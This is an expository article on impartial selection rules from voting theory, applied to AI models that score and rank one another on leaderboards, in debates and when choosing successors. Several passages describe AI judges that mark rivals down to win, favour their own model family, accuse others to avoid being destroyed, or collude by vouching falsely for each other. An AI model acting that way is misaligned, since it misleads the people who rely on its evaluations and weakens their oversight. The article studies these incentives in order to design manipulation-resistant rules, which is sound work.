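# Impartial selection among AI systems that judge and rank one another

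## When the judges are also the candidates

Impartial selection is a branch of voting theory about groups that choose one or more of their own members. Each member reports on the others by nominating, scoring or ranking them, and a rule turns these reports into a choice. A rule is impartial if no member's report can change that member's own chance of being chosen. Economists and computer scientists developed the theory for people, such as astronomers who review one another's requests for telescope time. It is now relevant to AI because developers use AI models to judge other AI models, and the judges are often candidates themselves.

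Leaderboards are the clearest case. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had twelve language models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Each model's rank depended on its peer score, the average of the scores the other eleven gave it. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses a similar procedure, except that each model sees all the answers to a question, including its own, in random order and without names, and then ranks them.

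Debates among models raise the same problem. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then vote on which answer the group should return, so each voter's own answer is among the candidates.

A developer may also use its current model to help choose a successor. The model scores several new versions, and the best one replaces it. If the developer keeps the current model when no new version beats it, the judge is itself a candidate. Even if the current model will be retired regardless, it may be judging versions that descend from it or learned from its outputs.

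In all three settings, an agent is a participant that both judges and can be chosen, and its report is whatever it submits about the others.

### Why deleting self-scores is not enough

Throwing out every score that an agent gives itself is an obvious safeguard, but it is not enough. In a small example, three models, A, B and C, score one another, and the one with the highest peer score wins.

| Judge | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
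|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 7 |
| B | 8 | – | 7 |
| C | 8 | 8 | – |
| Peer score | 8 | 8.5 | 7 |

B leads A by 8.5 to 8. If A lowers its score for B from 9 to 6, B's average drops to 7, and A wins without changing its own score. Any score for B below 8 would also have made A the winner.

Even C, the weakest of the three, can win this way. If C gives A a 5 and B a 4, A and B each average 6.5, below C's 7.

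Larger groups reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. With eleven judges per candidate, as in *Agents-as-Peers*, a judge that marks a rival down by three points on every answer lowers the rival's average by about 0.27. That can be enough to swap two adjacent candidates in a close ranking. Margalit and colleagues leave out self-ratings but note that a model's ratings of its competitors can still affect its own rank.

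### The nomination graph and the definition of impartiality

Most of the theory starts from nominations, which are simpler than scores. In a nomination graph, each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from i to j whenever i nominates j. An agent's indegree is the number of arrows pointing to it. Agents cannot nominate themselves, so no arrow runs from an agent to itself.

In an example adapted from *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey of the field by Olckers and Walsh (2022), agent a nominates b and c, while b and c nominate each other. Both b and c have two nominations, so a coin toss decides between them. If c withdraws its nomination of b, then b has only one and c wins outright.

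An impartial rule makes such moves pointless. Write f_i(G) for the probability that the rule selects agent i when the nomination graph is G. In the version that Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, use, a rule is impartial if for every agent i

f_i(G) = f_i(G′) whenever G and G′ differ only in i's outgoing arrows.

Under an impartial rule, if everyone else's nominations stay fixed, i's chance of being chosen is the same however it fills in its ballot. The definition uses probabilities because many rules use a lottery. In the example above, c raises its chance from one half to certainty by dropping a single arrow, so choosing the agent with the most nominations is not impartial.

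The definition also applies to scores. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, put the scores in a table with one row per judge and require that an agent's chance of being selected stay the same whenever only its own row changes. The three-model example violates this requirement, because A went from losing to winning by changing only its own row.

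*Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) shows that no tie-breaking rule can make choosing the agent with the most nominations impartial. Suppose agent 1 nominates 2, 2 nominates 3, 3 nominates 4, and 4 nominates 1. Everyone has one nomination, and the tie-break has to pick somebody, say agent 1. If agent 1 had nominated 3 instead of 2, then 3 would have won with two nominations, so whether agent 1 wins depends on its own ballot. The same argument works for whichever agent the tie-break picks. Although an agent's ballot doesn't change its own total, it can affect whether that agent wins by changing its rivals' totals.

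A pure lottery is impartial, but it ignores everything the agents know. Holzman and Moulin describe a better rule, majority with default. It names one agent in advance as the default and ignores that agent's vote. Any other agent wins if it receives more than half of the remaining votes, and if nobody does, the default agent wins. An agent cannot improve its own chances by changing which rival it votes for, because winning requires a fixed number of votes, not more votes than the next best candidate. The rule's drawbacks are that it discards the default agent's opinion and can select that agent without a single nomination. Much of the later research concerns how far better rules can reduce these losses.

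An impartial rule can still let agent i's report decide which of two rivals wins. Holzman and Moulin want a rule to allow this, because otherwise there would be little reason to ask i.

The condition rests on Holzman and Moulin's assumption that each agent's only selfish interest is in whether it wins, and that its opinion about who else deserves to win is disinterested. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) make the same assumption in *Sum of Us*, where an agent's payoff is 1 if the rule selects it and 0 if not. They call the resulting condition strategyproofness, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting. This gives the same equation, because if an agent can't gain by changing its ballot from G to G′ or from G′ to G, its chance of winning must be the same with either ballot.

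Under an impartial rule, an agent that cares only about whether it wins has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be honest or careful, because every possible report leaves it equally well off. If it also cares which of the others wins, it has a reason to lie again.

### From dividing a dollar to judging AI

The idea first appeared in *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), which considers partners who must split a profit when nobody outside the group can say who contributed what. Each partner reports only on the relative shares of the others, for example that one colleague deserves twice as much as another. A partner's own share depends only on what the others report.

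They distinguished two kinds of partiality. Overt partiality is judging one's own case, and forbidding people to report on themselves removes it. Covert partiality is using one's report on others to increase one's own share, as model A did when it marked down B. Removing the covert kind requires a carefully designed rule.

de Clippel and colleagues also required that if all the reports fit a single division, the rule should carry it out. With three partners, only one impartial rule meets this demand, and it leaves part of the dollar undistributed whenever the reports conflict. With four or more, they found rules that always pay out the whole dollar. The trick is to cut the dollar into as many equal parts as there are partners and to assign each part to a different partner as its residual claimant. The others divide that part among themselves without consulting the claimant, who receives what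 is left over.

A prize for one winner cannot be divided this way, and the theory of selection developed differently. Alon and colleagues (2011) let agents approve of as many others as they like and looked for rules that choose a fixed number of popular agents. One of their examples was a search engine that treats links between websites as votes, while each site's owner wants to appear among the top results. They measured how many nominations an impartial choice must give up. Holzman and Moulin studied the case in which everyone nominates exactly one other agent for a single prize, and asked which reasonable requirements an impartial choice can meet at once.

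The idea of testing AI systems by having them judge each other came up separately. In 2022 a contributor to an online forum proposed an experiment with two AIs, each built by a different team and cut off from the internet. Each AI reads the other's source code and must say whether the other is aligned, meaning that its goals agree with human values. Human experts check the arguments and mark an AI for destruction if the other has declared it unaligned, or if they find a flaw in the case made in its favour. If both pass, a lottery picks one survivor. To discourage the AIs from covering for each other, a condemned AI gets a 2% chance of release if it made a convincing case against the other.

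In this scheme, an AI's report affects its own chance of being selected. Suppose one AI has vouched for the other. If the second AI vouches in return, it faces a lottery with even odds. If it instead makes an accusation that the experts believe, it is the only candidate left, at least until the accused AI uses its right to revise its own verdict. Both honest and dishonest AIs have something to gain from accusing.

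An impartial version would let each AI's chance of survival depend only on the other's report. Such a rule could not also guarantee exactly one survivor unless it ignored both reports. With exactly one survivor, the two chances must always add up to 1, but changing one report could change only the other AI's chance, so both chances must be constant. A rule that may let both AIs survive, or neither, avoids this problem.

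In a 2025 paper, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm cite this proposal as a case for impartial rules and compare it with ancient Athens, where citizens voted on whom to expel from the city. A citizen who feared expulsion had reason to vote for someone already likely to attract many votes, whether or not that person deserved expulsion. The researchers argue that it would be similarly naive to expect an AI at risk of destruction to report truthfully on other AIs if the truth reduced its own chance of survival. Selection here is a punishment instead of a prize, but impartiality still means that an AI's report must not affect its own chance of being selected.

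The definition is seriously limited because it covers only agents that act alone. The 2022 proposal's author came to think that two unaligned AIs would probably agree to vouch for each other falsely. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects more generally that AIs capable enough to matter would likely collude. An impartial rule does not prevent this, because agents that cannot help themselves can still trade favours. Alon and colleagues define a stricter condition, group strategyproofness, under which no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members.

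### Strategic and unintended slant

So far we have assumed that judges slant their reports deliberately to gain an advantage. People do this in some of the studies that Olckers and Walsh review. Employees gave their coworkers lower grades when they were competing for promotion, and participants in laboratory contests sabotaged their peers to win a prize. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) makes the same assumption about AI and treats evaluation as a game in which agents manipulate what they submit.

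A report can also be slanted unintentionally. Training may lead a language model to score a certain style of answer highly, and its own answers are likely to have that style. Margalit and colleagues describe their twelve models as prompted evaluators, not strategic optimizers. Most of the models nevertheless scored their own answers higher than the other models scored them, even with the names hidden. A model might do this because it recognises its own style, prefers the kind of answer it tends to write, or scores all answers leniently, and the gap doesn't show which.

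In principle, changing the stakes can distinguish strategic scoring from bias. A strategic agent should mark its rivals down only when this helps it win, while a biased judge should give the same slanted scores even when nothing depends on them.

An impartial rule removes a strategic agent's motive to score rivals dishonestly, because an agent's scores cannot affect its own chance of being selected. The rule does not correct scores that are biased for other reasons. If A underrates B merely out of taste, A's own chance does not change, but B may still lose to C because of it.

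Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the extra support a judge gives to outputs from its own model family, such as Llama or Gemma. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found family preference in all four families they tested. They compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, so that a family of strong models would not be mistaken for a favoured one. A lineage is broader than a family and includes all models linked by a shared base model, developer or training data, including a model's successors.

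Deleting self-scores addresses the most direct effect of self-preference bias, but not family preference. If A and C belong to the same family, A's generous score for C still counts toward C's average. An impartial rule allows this too, because it guarantees only that A's report can't affect A's own chance of being selected. A can still raise the chances of a sibling or successor.

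## Choosing one winner: partition, random order and their limits

Choosing the agent with the most nominations is not impartial, so an impartial rule must sometimes choose an agent with fewer. Researchers have proved limits on how close any impartial rule can come to the highest number of nominations, and then found rules that reach some of those limits.

In an example vote among five agents, A, C and D nominate B, while B and E nominate C. B has three nominations, C has two, and the others have none.

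### The approximation ratio

Call the agent with the most nominations the favourite, and write Δ for the number of nominations it has. For any one nomination graph, a rule secures the share

(expected number of nominations of the selected agent) / Δ,

where "expected" means the average over the rule's own lottery. The rule's approximation ratio is the lowest share it can end up with on any graph that contains at least one nomination. In the example, choosing C secures a share of 2/3, and tossing a coin between B and C secures 5/6. A rule with a ratio of 1/2 guarantees at least half of the favourite's nominations on average, however the agents vote. Alon and colleagues write the fraction the other way up, so a ratio of 4 in their paper is 1/4 here.

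The ratio measures votes, not quality. Suppose C is the better model, and A and D nominated B only because they like its style. A rule with a perfect ratio of 1 would then pick the wrong model every time. A share of 2/3 also doesn't mean the winner is two thirds as good as the favourite, because C could be B's equal or much worse. Researchers in this field study how closely a rule can follow the votes, and leave open whether the votes reflect quality.

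### Two agents are enough to prove the basic limits

Suppose two agents, 1 and 2, can each nominate the other or abstain, and a deterministic rule (one that uses no lottery) picks the winner. If both nominate each other, the rule has to choose one of them, say agent 1. Now suppose agent 2 withdraws its nomination. Under an impartial rule, this cannot change whether agent 2 wins, so agent 1 still wins. But agent 1 now has no nominations and agent 2 has one, so the rule's ratio is 0.

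The same argument, from Alon and colleagues, works if the rule chooses agent 2. Adding more agents who abstain doesn't help, because a rule that picks one of them picks an agent who received no votes. So no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee any positive ratio when agents may abstain.

A lottery does better, but *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) explains why no impartial rule can have a ratio above 1/2. When agents 1 and 2 nominate each other, their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one of them, say agent 2, wins with probability at most 1/2. If agent 2 withdraws its nomination of agent 1, its own chance stays the same because the rule is impartial. Agent 2 is now the only agent with a nomination, so the winner's expected number of nominations is at most 1/2, when the best possible is 1.

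### Compulsory voting does not remove the problem

Both proofs depend on an agent abstaining. Holzman and Moulin showed that deterministic rules remain in trouble even if everyone must nominate exactly one other agent. They considered two modest requirements:

- **Positive unanimity:** an agent wins if all the others nominate it.
- **Negative unanimity:** an agent without any nominations never wins.

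No deterministic impartial rule meets both conditions. With three agents, no such rule satisfies even positive unanimity alone. Let agent 1 nominate 2, 2 nominate 3 and 3 nominate 1, and suppose the rule picks agent 1. If agent 1 switches its vote to agent 3, then agent 3 has the votes of both others, so positive unanimity requires that agent 3 win. But impartiality requires that agent 1 still win.

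With four or more agents, a rule can meet positive or negative unanimity but not both, and the proof is much harder. Majority with default meets positive unanimity, but its default agent can win with no votes. Holzman and Moulin also describe a variant in which one designated agent names the default. The default then always has at least that agent's vote, so negative unanimity holds. But the designated agent can never win, even if all the others nominate it.

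The theorem also limits the ratio, as *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) notes. In a group of n agents, a deterministic impartial rule must sometimes pick an agent with no votes or pass over an agent with all n − 1 possible votes. In the second case, only one vote is left for anybody else, so the winner has at most one. The ratio is therefore at most 1/(n − 1), or 1/11 for a panel of twelve models. A rule that always chooses the nominee of one fixed judge reaches this limit, so consulting the rest of the panel cannot improve a deterministic rule's worst-case ratio.

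Holzman and Moulin also proved that if ballots are anonymous, meaning that a deterministic rule depends only on how many votes each agent has and not on who cast them, the rule can be impartial only by always picking the same agent. Under an impartial rule, agent i's ballot cannot affect whether i wins. If the rule also treats all ballots alike, no one else's ballot can affect whether i wins either. The same holds for every agent, so the winner never changes.

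Holzman and Moulin's own proposal does this with fixed districts. An agent becomes a local winner if more than half of its district nominates it. If there are several local winners, the votes of all the other agents decide between them. If there are none, a default agent wins. To keep the rule impartial, the default agent's vote doesn't count in the district stage. Under this rule, every agent can win and can influence whether any other agent wins. The default agent can still win without support, but Holzman and Moulin argue that this would be rare when there are many districts and their members tend to vote for one another.

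### Splitting the agents into voters and candidates

Randomised rules can do much better in the worst case. The simplest is the two-group partition mechanism of Alon and colleagues. A coin toss makes each agent either a voter or a candidate, and only votes from voters to candidates count. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. If every agent becomes a voter, the rule draws the winner at random from the whole group.

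The rule is impartial because no agent whose vote counts can win by receiving votes. Such an agent can win only in the random draw, which ignores the votes.

Its ratio of 1/4 follows from two coin tosses. The favourite is a candidate with probability 1/2. When it is, each of its Δ nominators is a voter with probability 1/2, so on average Δ/2 of its votes count. The winner has at least as many counted votes as the favourite. The expected number of nominations for the winner is therefore at least

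1/2 × Δ/2 = Δ/4.

No better guarantee is possible for this rule. Suppose only one agent in a large group nominates anyone. Its nominee wins only if the nominator is a voter and the nominee a candidate, which happens a quarter of the time, or if the nominee wins a random tie-break, which is unlikely.

The rule does better when the favourite has more votes. Fischer and Klimm found that for an even number Δ it secures at least

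1/2 − C(Δ, Δ/2) / 2^(Δ+2),

where C(Δ, Δ/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the Δ nominators. This gives 3/8 for a favourite with two votes and about 0.44 for one with ten. Fischer and Klimm, in the journal version of *Optimal Impartial Selection*, note that the figure approaches 1/2 as Δ grows. The guarantee can't go beyond 1/2, because half the time the favourite is a voter, and the remaining candidates may have hardly any nominations.

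Fischer and Klimm improved the rule by using more groups and taking them in order. Agents in earlier groups vote on agents in later ones, and the rule updates the best candidate so far after each group. With k groups the ratio is at least (k − 1)/2k, which is 1/3 for three groups and 0.45 for ten. With enough groups, each agent almost always has a group to itself, and the rule becomes the permutation mechanism.

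### Going through the agents in random order

The permutation mechanism works as follows:

1. Put the agents in random order. The first agent becomes the leader, with a count of 0.
2. When the next agent comes up, count its nominations from agents that have already had their turn, but leave out the current leader's vote.
3. If this number is at least as high as the leader's count, the newcomer becomes the leader. If the old leader nominated the newcomer, add that vote to the newcomer's count. If the number is lower, the newcomer is out, and the leader keeps its count.
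4. After the last agent has had its turn, the leader wins.

In the five-agent example, the order D, C, A, B, E gives this result:

| Agent whose turn it is | Leader and its count | Newcomer's counted votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | – | D leads with 0 |
| C | D, 0 | 0 | C leads with 0 |
| A | C, 0 | 0 | A leads with 0 |
| B | A, 0 | 2 (from D and C) | B takes the lead, and A's vote brings its count to 3 |
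| E | B, 3 | 0 | B stays in the lead and wins |

B loses under the order B, E, C, D, A. B goes first, before any votes can count for it. E then ties B at 0 and takes the lead, which eliminates B. When C comes up, B's vote puts C ahead of E, and E's vote then raises C's count to 2. D and A have no votes, so C wins with two votes although B has three.

B wins in 74 of the 120 possible orders and C wins in the other 46. The winner averages about 2.6 nominations, compared with 1.9 under the two-group partition mechanism.

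#### Why the leader's vote has to wait

The rule holds back the leader's vote because the leader can still win. For example, the order might be E, C, B, A, D. E's vote gives C the lead with a count of 1, and B, whom C nominated, comes next. If C's vote counted now, B would draw level and take the lead. C would then lose because of its own vote, when it could have won by nominating someone else. Under the actual rule, B has no counted votes when its turn comes, so C stays ahead and wins.

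Once a newcomer takes the lead without the old leader's vote, the old leader can no longer win, so the rule can safely count the old leader's vote. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) explains more generally that the rule uses an agent's vote only after that agent can no longer win.

#### Why the ratio is 1/2

Bousquet and colleagues also give a short proof that the permutation mechanism has a ratio of 1/2. Suppose j of the favourite's Δ nominators come before it in the order. When its turn comes, at least j − 1 of these nominators' votes count, because at most one of them can be the current leader.

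If the favourite takes the lead, the rule adds the missing vote, and its count is j. If it does not, the leader's count is higher than the favourite's counted votes, so it is at least j. From then on the leader's count can never fall, because a newcomer needs at least as many votes to take over, so the eventual winner has at least j nominations.

The favourite is equally likely to come first, second or in any later position among itself and its Δ nominators. Every value of j from 0 to Δ is therefore equally likely, and the average is

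(0 + 1 + … + Δ) / (Δ + 1) = Δ/2.

This proof requires adding the old leader's vote late, because otherwise the favourite might take the lead with a count of only j − 1.

No impartial rule can have a ratio above 1/2, by the two-agent argument, so the permutation mechanism has the best possible ratio. Alon and colleagues had conjectured that a ratio of 1/2 was achievable, and Fischer and Klimm confirmed this by discovering the mechanism.

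### When the worst case is too gloomy

The permutation mechanism does worst when the group casts only one vote in total. The nominee then wins only if its nominator comes before it in the random order, which happens half the time. Most real elections are less extreme.

#### Exactly one vote each

If every agent casts exactly one vote, the permutation mechanism has a ratio of 2/3. Fischer and Klimm proved that the ratio was at least 7/12 and later raised this bound to 67/108, or about 0.62. They knew that the ratio could not exceed 2/3, and Cembrano and colleagues proved in 2023 that it reaches this upper bound.

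The difficult case is a large group in which the favourite has two votes and almost everyone else has one. Many of these rivals will come after their only nominator and reach a count of 1. The favourite is then sure to win only if both of its nominators come before it, which happens with probability 1/3. Otherwise the winner usually has one vote. The winner therefore has about 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 votes on average, two thirds of the favourite's two.

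The guarantee improves as the favourite gets more votes. For an even number Δ, Cembrano and colleagues found that it is exactly

(3Δ + 2) / (4Δ + 4).

This is 0.70 for a favourite with four votes and 0.73 for one with ten.

Even with compulsory voting and a lottery, the ratio cannot exceed 5/6. In the earlier example, three agents nominate one another in a circle. If the rule always picks a winner, at least one of them, say agent 1, must win with probability 1/3 or more. Agent 1 keeps this chance if it switches its vote to agent 3. Agent 3 then has two votes but wins at most two thirds of the time, so the winner has at most 5/3 votes on average, which is 5/6 of the maximum.

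Cembrano and colleagues used more complicated graphs to lower this limit to 76/105, about 0.724, for a rule that must work for groups of every size. They also built a rule with a ratio of about 0.669, slightly better than the permutation mechanism. The best possible ratio is therefore between about 0.669 and 0.724. When Cembrano and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2025, they listed no better rule for groups without outside predictions.

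#### A favourite with many votes

Bousquet and colleagues found that when the favourite has many votes, the permutation mechanism selects an agent whose expected number of votes is close to 3/4 of the favourite's, whether or not other agents abstain.

To see where the 3/4 comes from, remove the favourite from the vote and let x be the final leader's count. Now put the favourite back at a random point in the order. Its many nominators are spread fairly evenly, so it has more than x of them ahead of it unless it falls within roughly the first x/Δ of the order. The favourite therefore wins with probability of about 1 − x/Δ, and otherwise the winner has at least x votes. The average is about

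(1 − x/Δ) × Δ + (x/Δ) × x = Δ − x + x²/Δ.

This reaches its minimum of 3Δ/4 when x is half of Δ, so the permutation mechanism does worst when the favourite has rivals about half as popular as itself.

Random order wastes votes here because the favourite often comes up before most of its nominators. Bousquet and colleagues designed the slicing mechanism to avoid this. It first draws a small random sample of agents, who give up their chance to win, and uses their votes to estimate how popular everyone else is. It then sorts the remaining agents into slices by estimated popularity and goes through the slices from least to most popular. By the time the strongest candidates come up, nearly all the other agents can no longer win, so their votes count.

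For any small margin of error ε, this rule secures at least a fraction 1 − ε of the favourite's votes, provided the favourite has enough votes. The number needed depends on ε but not on the size of the group. This is encouraging for large groups but of little use to a panel of twelve models, where no model can have more than eleven nominations. A sample of one tenth would be a single model, whose votes would be a poor guide to how popular the others are.

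### Guarantees in votes instead of ratios

The ratio of the winner's votes to the favourite's is the same whether the winner falls short by one vote out of one or by a thousand out of a thousand. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, therefore proposed measuring the shortfall, the favourite's votes minus the winner's. A rule has an additive guarantee if it keeps the shortfall below some number that depends on the size of the group.

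One rule for groups where everyone casts one vote starts with a random sample of roughly √n agents. Anyone outside the sample who is nominated by a sampled agent becomes a candidate. The votes of all non-candidates then decide among the candidates. The sample can produce at most about √n candidates, so the rule ignores few votes, and a very popular agent is likely to have a nominator in the sample. The expected shortfall is on the order of √n, but the rule may occasionally return no winner.

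If agents can nominate as many others as they like, Caragiannis and colleagues use a larger sample, whose members choose the winner from everyone outside it. The expected shortfall is then larger, of the order of n^(2/3) × (ln n)^(1/3). For a group of only twelve models, their sample-size formula gives twelve random draws, so the guarantee provides no useful bound.

Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* that deterministic rules can also have useful additive guarantees. Their rule goes through the agents one at a time, starting with the most popular, and deletes the ballot of each agent whose remaining votes reach the lower of two thresholds. It then selects the agent with the most remaining votes if that agent reaches the higher threshold, and otherwise selects nobody. With suitable thresholds, an agent that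 could win has no influence on which votes remain.

How well this works depends on how many votes each agent may cast. If n agents cast up to k votes each, there are at most nk votes, so at most nk/t agents can have t votes or more. Deleting their ballots removes at most nk/t votes from any candidate. A low threshold t leads to many deletions, but with a high one the rule often selects nobody. The two losses balance when t is about √(nk), and the shortfall is of the same order.

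| Votes each agent may cast | Shortfall with a lottery | Shortfall without a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| One | Order of √n | At most √(8n) |
| Up to about √n | Order of n^(2/3) × (ln n)^(1/3) | Order of n^(3/4) |
| Any number | Order of n^(2/3) × (ln n)^(1/3) | Up to n − 1 |

With 5,000 agents and one vote each, the deterministic rule picks a winner at most 200 votes behind the favourite. If the favourite has 4,000 votes, the winner has at least 3,800. But with twelve agents, the same formula allows a shortfall of more than nine votes out of a possible eleven. For groups of fewer than 32, majority with default has a better guarantee, a shortfall of at most about n/2 votes.

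Cembrano and colleagues proved that deterministic rules have no useful guarantee when agents can nominate any number of others. For every such rule, there is a case where all the other agents nominate one agent, but the rule selects nobody or an agent with no nominations. This matters for AI leaderboards because each model usually judges all the others. If a developer turned those judgments into nominations without limiting their number, only a rule that uses a lottery could offer a useful worst-case guarantee.

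### Returning several agents

Another way around the impossibility results is to let the number of winners vary. In *Impartial nomination correspondences*, Tamura and Ohseto (2014) found that a rule that may return several agents can be impartial and still satisfy both positive and negative unanimity.

Their rule, plurality with runners-up, is for groups where each agent casts one vote. It returns every agent with the highest number of votes. If only one agent has the highest number, the rule also returns any agent who is one vote behind and voted for that leader. Such a runner-up could have forced a tie by voting for somebody else, so an impartial rule has to include it whichever way it votes. In the five-agent example, the rule returns both B and C, because C is one vote behind B and voted for it.

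*Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) extended this idea to agents with several votes. For each agent, the paper's rule deletes that agent's ballot, recounts the votes, and selects the agent if it now comes first, using a fixed order to break ties. The rule is impartial because an agent's own ballot cannot affect whether that agent is selected.

Every agent on the resulting list has at most one vote fewer than the favourite, because deleting a ballot takes at most one vote from each rival. If each agent casts at most d votes, the list has at most d + 1 members. This is because an agent passes its test only if it nominated everyone ranked above it, since deleting its ballot would otherwise leave a rival ahead. The lowest-ranked agent on the list therefore has at most d others above it.

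Cembrano and colleagues proved that the loss of one vote is unavoidable in groups of three or more. No impartial rule can guarantee that everyone on its list has the highest number of votes, however long the list may be. A strict limit on the length costs more. For at most k agents out of n, their best rule guarantees that everyone on the list is within

⌊(n − 2)/(k − 1)⌋ + 1

votes of the favourite, where the brackets mean rounding down. With twelve models, a list of up to six can include models three votes behind, and a list of up to three can include models six votes behind. It is not known whether a better trade-off is possible.

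These rules are impartial about who gets on the list, but not necessarily about who is then chosen from it. Suppose a developer uses plurality with runners-up in the five-agent example and then tosses a coin between B and C. B has a 1/2 chance of winning. If B had nominated A instead of C, C would have had only one vote and missed the list, and B would have won for certain. The method therefore suits decisions about who gets a place on the list, such as which models qualify for further testing. If only one of the listed models can win, each has a reason to keep the others off the list.

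## Choosing several winners or a full ranking, and the accuracy lost

Under rules such as plurality with runners-up, the number of winners depends on the votes. Many organisers, however, have a fixed number of places to fill, such as five slots for further testing or thirty grants. Others need a full ranking of the agents, for example for a leaderboard.

Researchers call the problem of choosing several winners k-selection, where k is the number of places to fill. The approximation ratio is again a worst-case measure, but it now compares the winners' expected total nominations with the total for the k most nominated agents.

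### Why extra places help

A deterministic rule with one place has a ratio of 0, because it may have to pass over the only agent with a nomination. When there are more places, passing over one good agent lowers the ratio less. *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices* (Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm, 2017) shows this with k + 1 agents in a circle, each of whom nominates the next. A deterministic rule with k places must leave out at least one agent, say agent 1. If agent 1 withdraws its nomination of agent 2, it must still lose, because the rule is impartial. The k agents who still have a nomination include agent 1, so the rule can pick at most k − 1 of them. The ratio is therefore at most (k − 1)/k, which is 0 for one place, 1/2 for two and 9/10 for ten.

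Choosing several winners helps a deterministic impartial rule only if the rule may leave places empty. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that always fills exactly k places has a ratio of 0, for any k smaller than the group. Even a rule that always picks eleven of twelve models must sometimes leave out the only model with any nominations.

### Filling two places

*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2019) shows that filling two places by running a one-winner rule, removing the winner and running the rule again is not impartial. In an example adapted from theirs, three agents each divide one point between the other two, and two draws pick the winners with chances proportional to their points. If everyone divides equally, each agent wins a place with probability 2/3. If agent 3 instead gives its whole point to agent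 1, agent 3's own chance rises to 11/15, because agent 1 then wins the first draw half the time, and when it does, agent 3 holds two thirds of the points left for the second.

Running two impartial rules side by side on the same votes keeps the selection impartial, because an agent cannot affect its own chance of being chosen under either rule. The only drawback is that both may choose the same agent, which leaves a place empty.

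The bidirectional permutation mechanism of Bjelde and colleagues puts the agents in a fixed order and runs the permutation mechanism once from front to back and once from back to front. In the earlier example, A, C and D nominate B, while B and E nominate C. With the order B, A, C, D, E, the forward pass selects C and the backward pass selects B. With alphabetical order, both passes select B, so B is the only winner.

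This rule has a ratio of 1/2 without a lottery. The forward winner has at least as many nominations from agents ahead of it as the favourite has from agents ahead of the favourite. Likewise, the backward winner has at least as many from agents behind it as the favourite has from agents behind the favourite. Each of the favourite's Δ nominators is either ahead of it or behind it, so the winners have at least Δ nominations between them. The two most popular agents have at most 2Δ between them. No deterministic rule for two places can do better, by the circle argument.

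With a random order, the ratio rises to 2/3. Any other agent is equally likely to come before, between or after the two most nominated agents. On average, the forward pass therefore counts two thirds of the votes for whichever of the two comes later, and the backward pass counts two thirds of the votes for the other.

Choosing exactly two winners is harder than choosing up to two. The best rule Bjelde and colleagues found for exactly two has a ratio of 7/12, or about 0.58. They also showed that, with three agents, the best possible ratio is 2/3 for exactly two winners and 3/4 for up to two.

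### One winner from each of k groups

The rule with a ratio of 7/12 is the simplest case of a method for any number of places:

1. Assign each agent at random to one of k groups, and put all the agents in random order.
2. Run the permutation mechanism within each group. Count every vote from outside the group, as well as votes from group members who can no longer win.
3. Give each group's final leader a place. If a group has no members, draw a winner at random from the agents without a place.

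Bjelde and colleagues proved that the ratio is exactly

k/(k + 1) × (1 − ((k − 1)/k)^(k+1)).

They also found that no impartial rule for two or more places can exceed (k + 1)/(k + 2) if at least two agents must lose.

| Places | Ratio of the k-group rule | Upper limit for any impartial rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.615 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.917 |
| 30 | 0.629 | 0.969 |
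| Limit for large k | 0.632 (1 − 1/e) | 1 |

The k-group rule improves so little because good agents can land in the same group. In its worst case, one agent nominates k others and nobody else votes. The k nominees fall at random into k groups, and each group can select only one agent. When k is large, about 37% (1/e) of the groups contain no nominee, so each of those selects an agent nobody nominated.

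Bjelde and colleagues suspect that the upper limits are closer to the truth, because Alon and colleagues already had a rule that is nearly optimal when the number of places is very large. In 2025, Cembrano and colleagues still listed the k-group rule as the best known rule with a lottery. For deterministic rules with three or more places, they reported a wide gap between the best known ratio, 1/k, and the upper limit, (k − 1)/k. The bidirectional mechanism achieves 1/k by filling only two of the places.

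### Exact Dollar Partition

Computer scientists have also designed rules for grant programmes and conferences, where each agent reviews only a few others and gives scores or rankings. These rules have weaker proofs, and their designers rely on simulations to show their accuracy.

Aziz and colleagues designed Exact Dollar Partition, which borrows the idea of dividing a dollar from de Clippel and colleagues. It fills k places among n agents as follows:

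1. Divide the agents into groups of nearly equal size, and have each agent review m agents outside its own group.
2. Let each agent split one point among the agents it reviews, in proportion to its scores.
3. Add up the points that each group's members received, and divide by n to get the group's share.
4. Multiply the share by k to get the group's quota of places.
5. Round each quota up or down by a lottery that fills exactly k places and gives each group its quota on average.
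6. Within each group, give the places to the members with the most points.

In one of their examples, eight agents in four pairs compete for five places. The pairs' quotas are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Each pair gets one place, and the lottery gives the fifth to the last pair with a probability of about 0.55.

An agent always gives exactly one point to agents outside its group, so it cannot change its own group's share. It also cannot affect how its group's members compare with one another. Even if several members of a group act together, they cannot help themselves or each other, so an organiser can put agents who might collude in the same group.

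The rule needs a lottery to round the quotas. Aziz and colleagues show that without a lottery, an impartial rule would have to set a group's number of places from its own quota alone. A group with a quota of 1.5 would then always get one place or always get two, so two such groups could together get one place too few or one too many.

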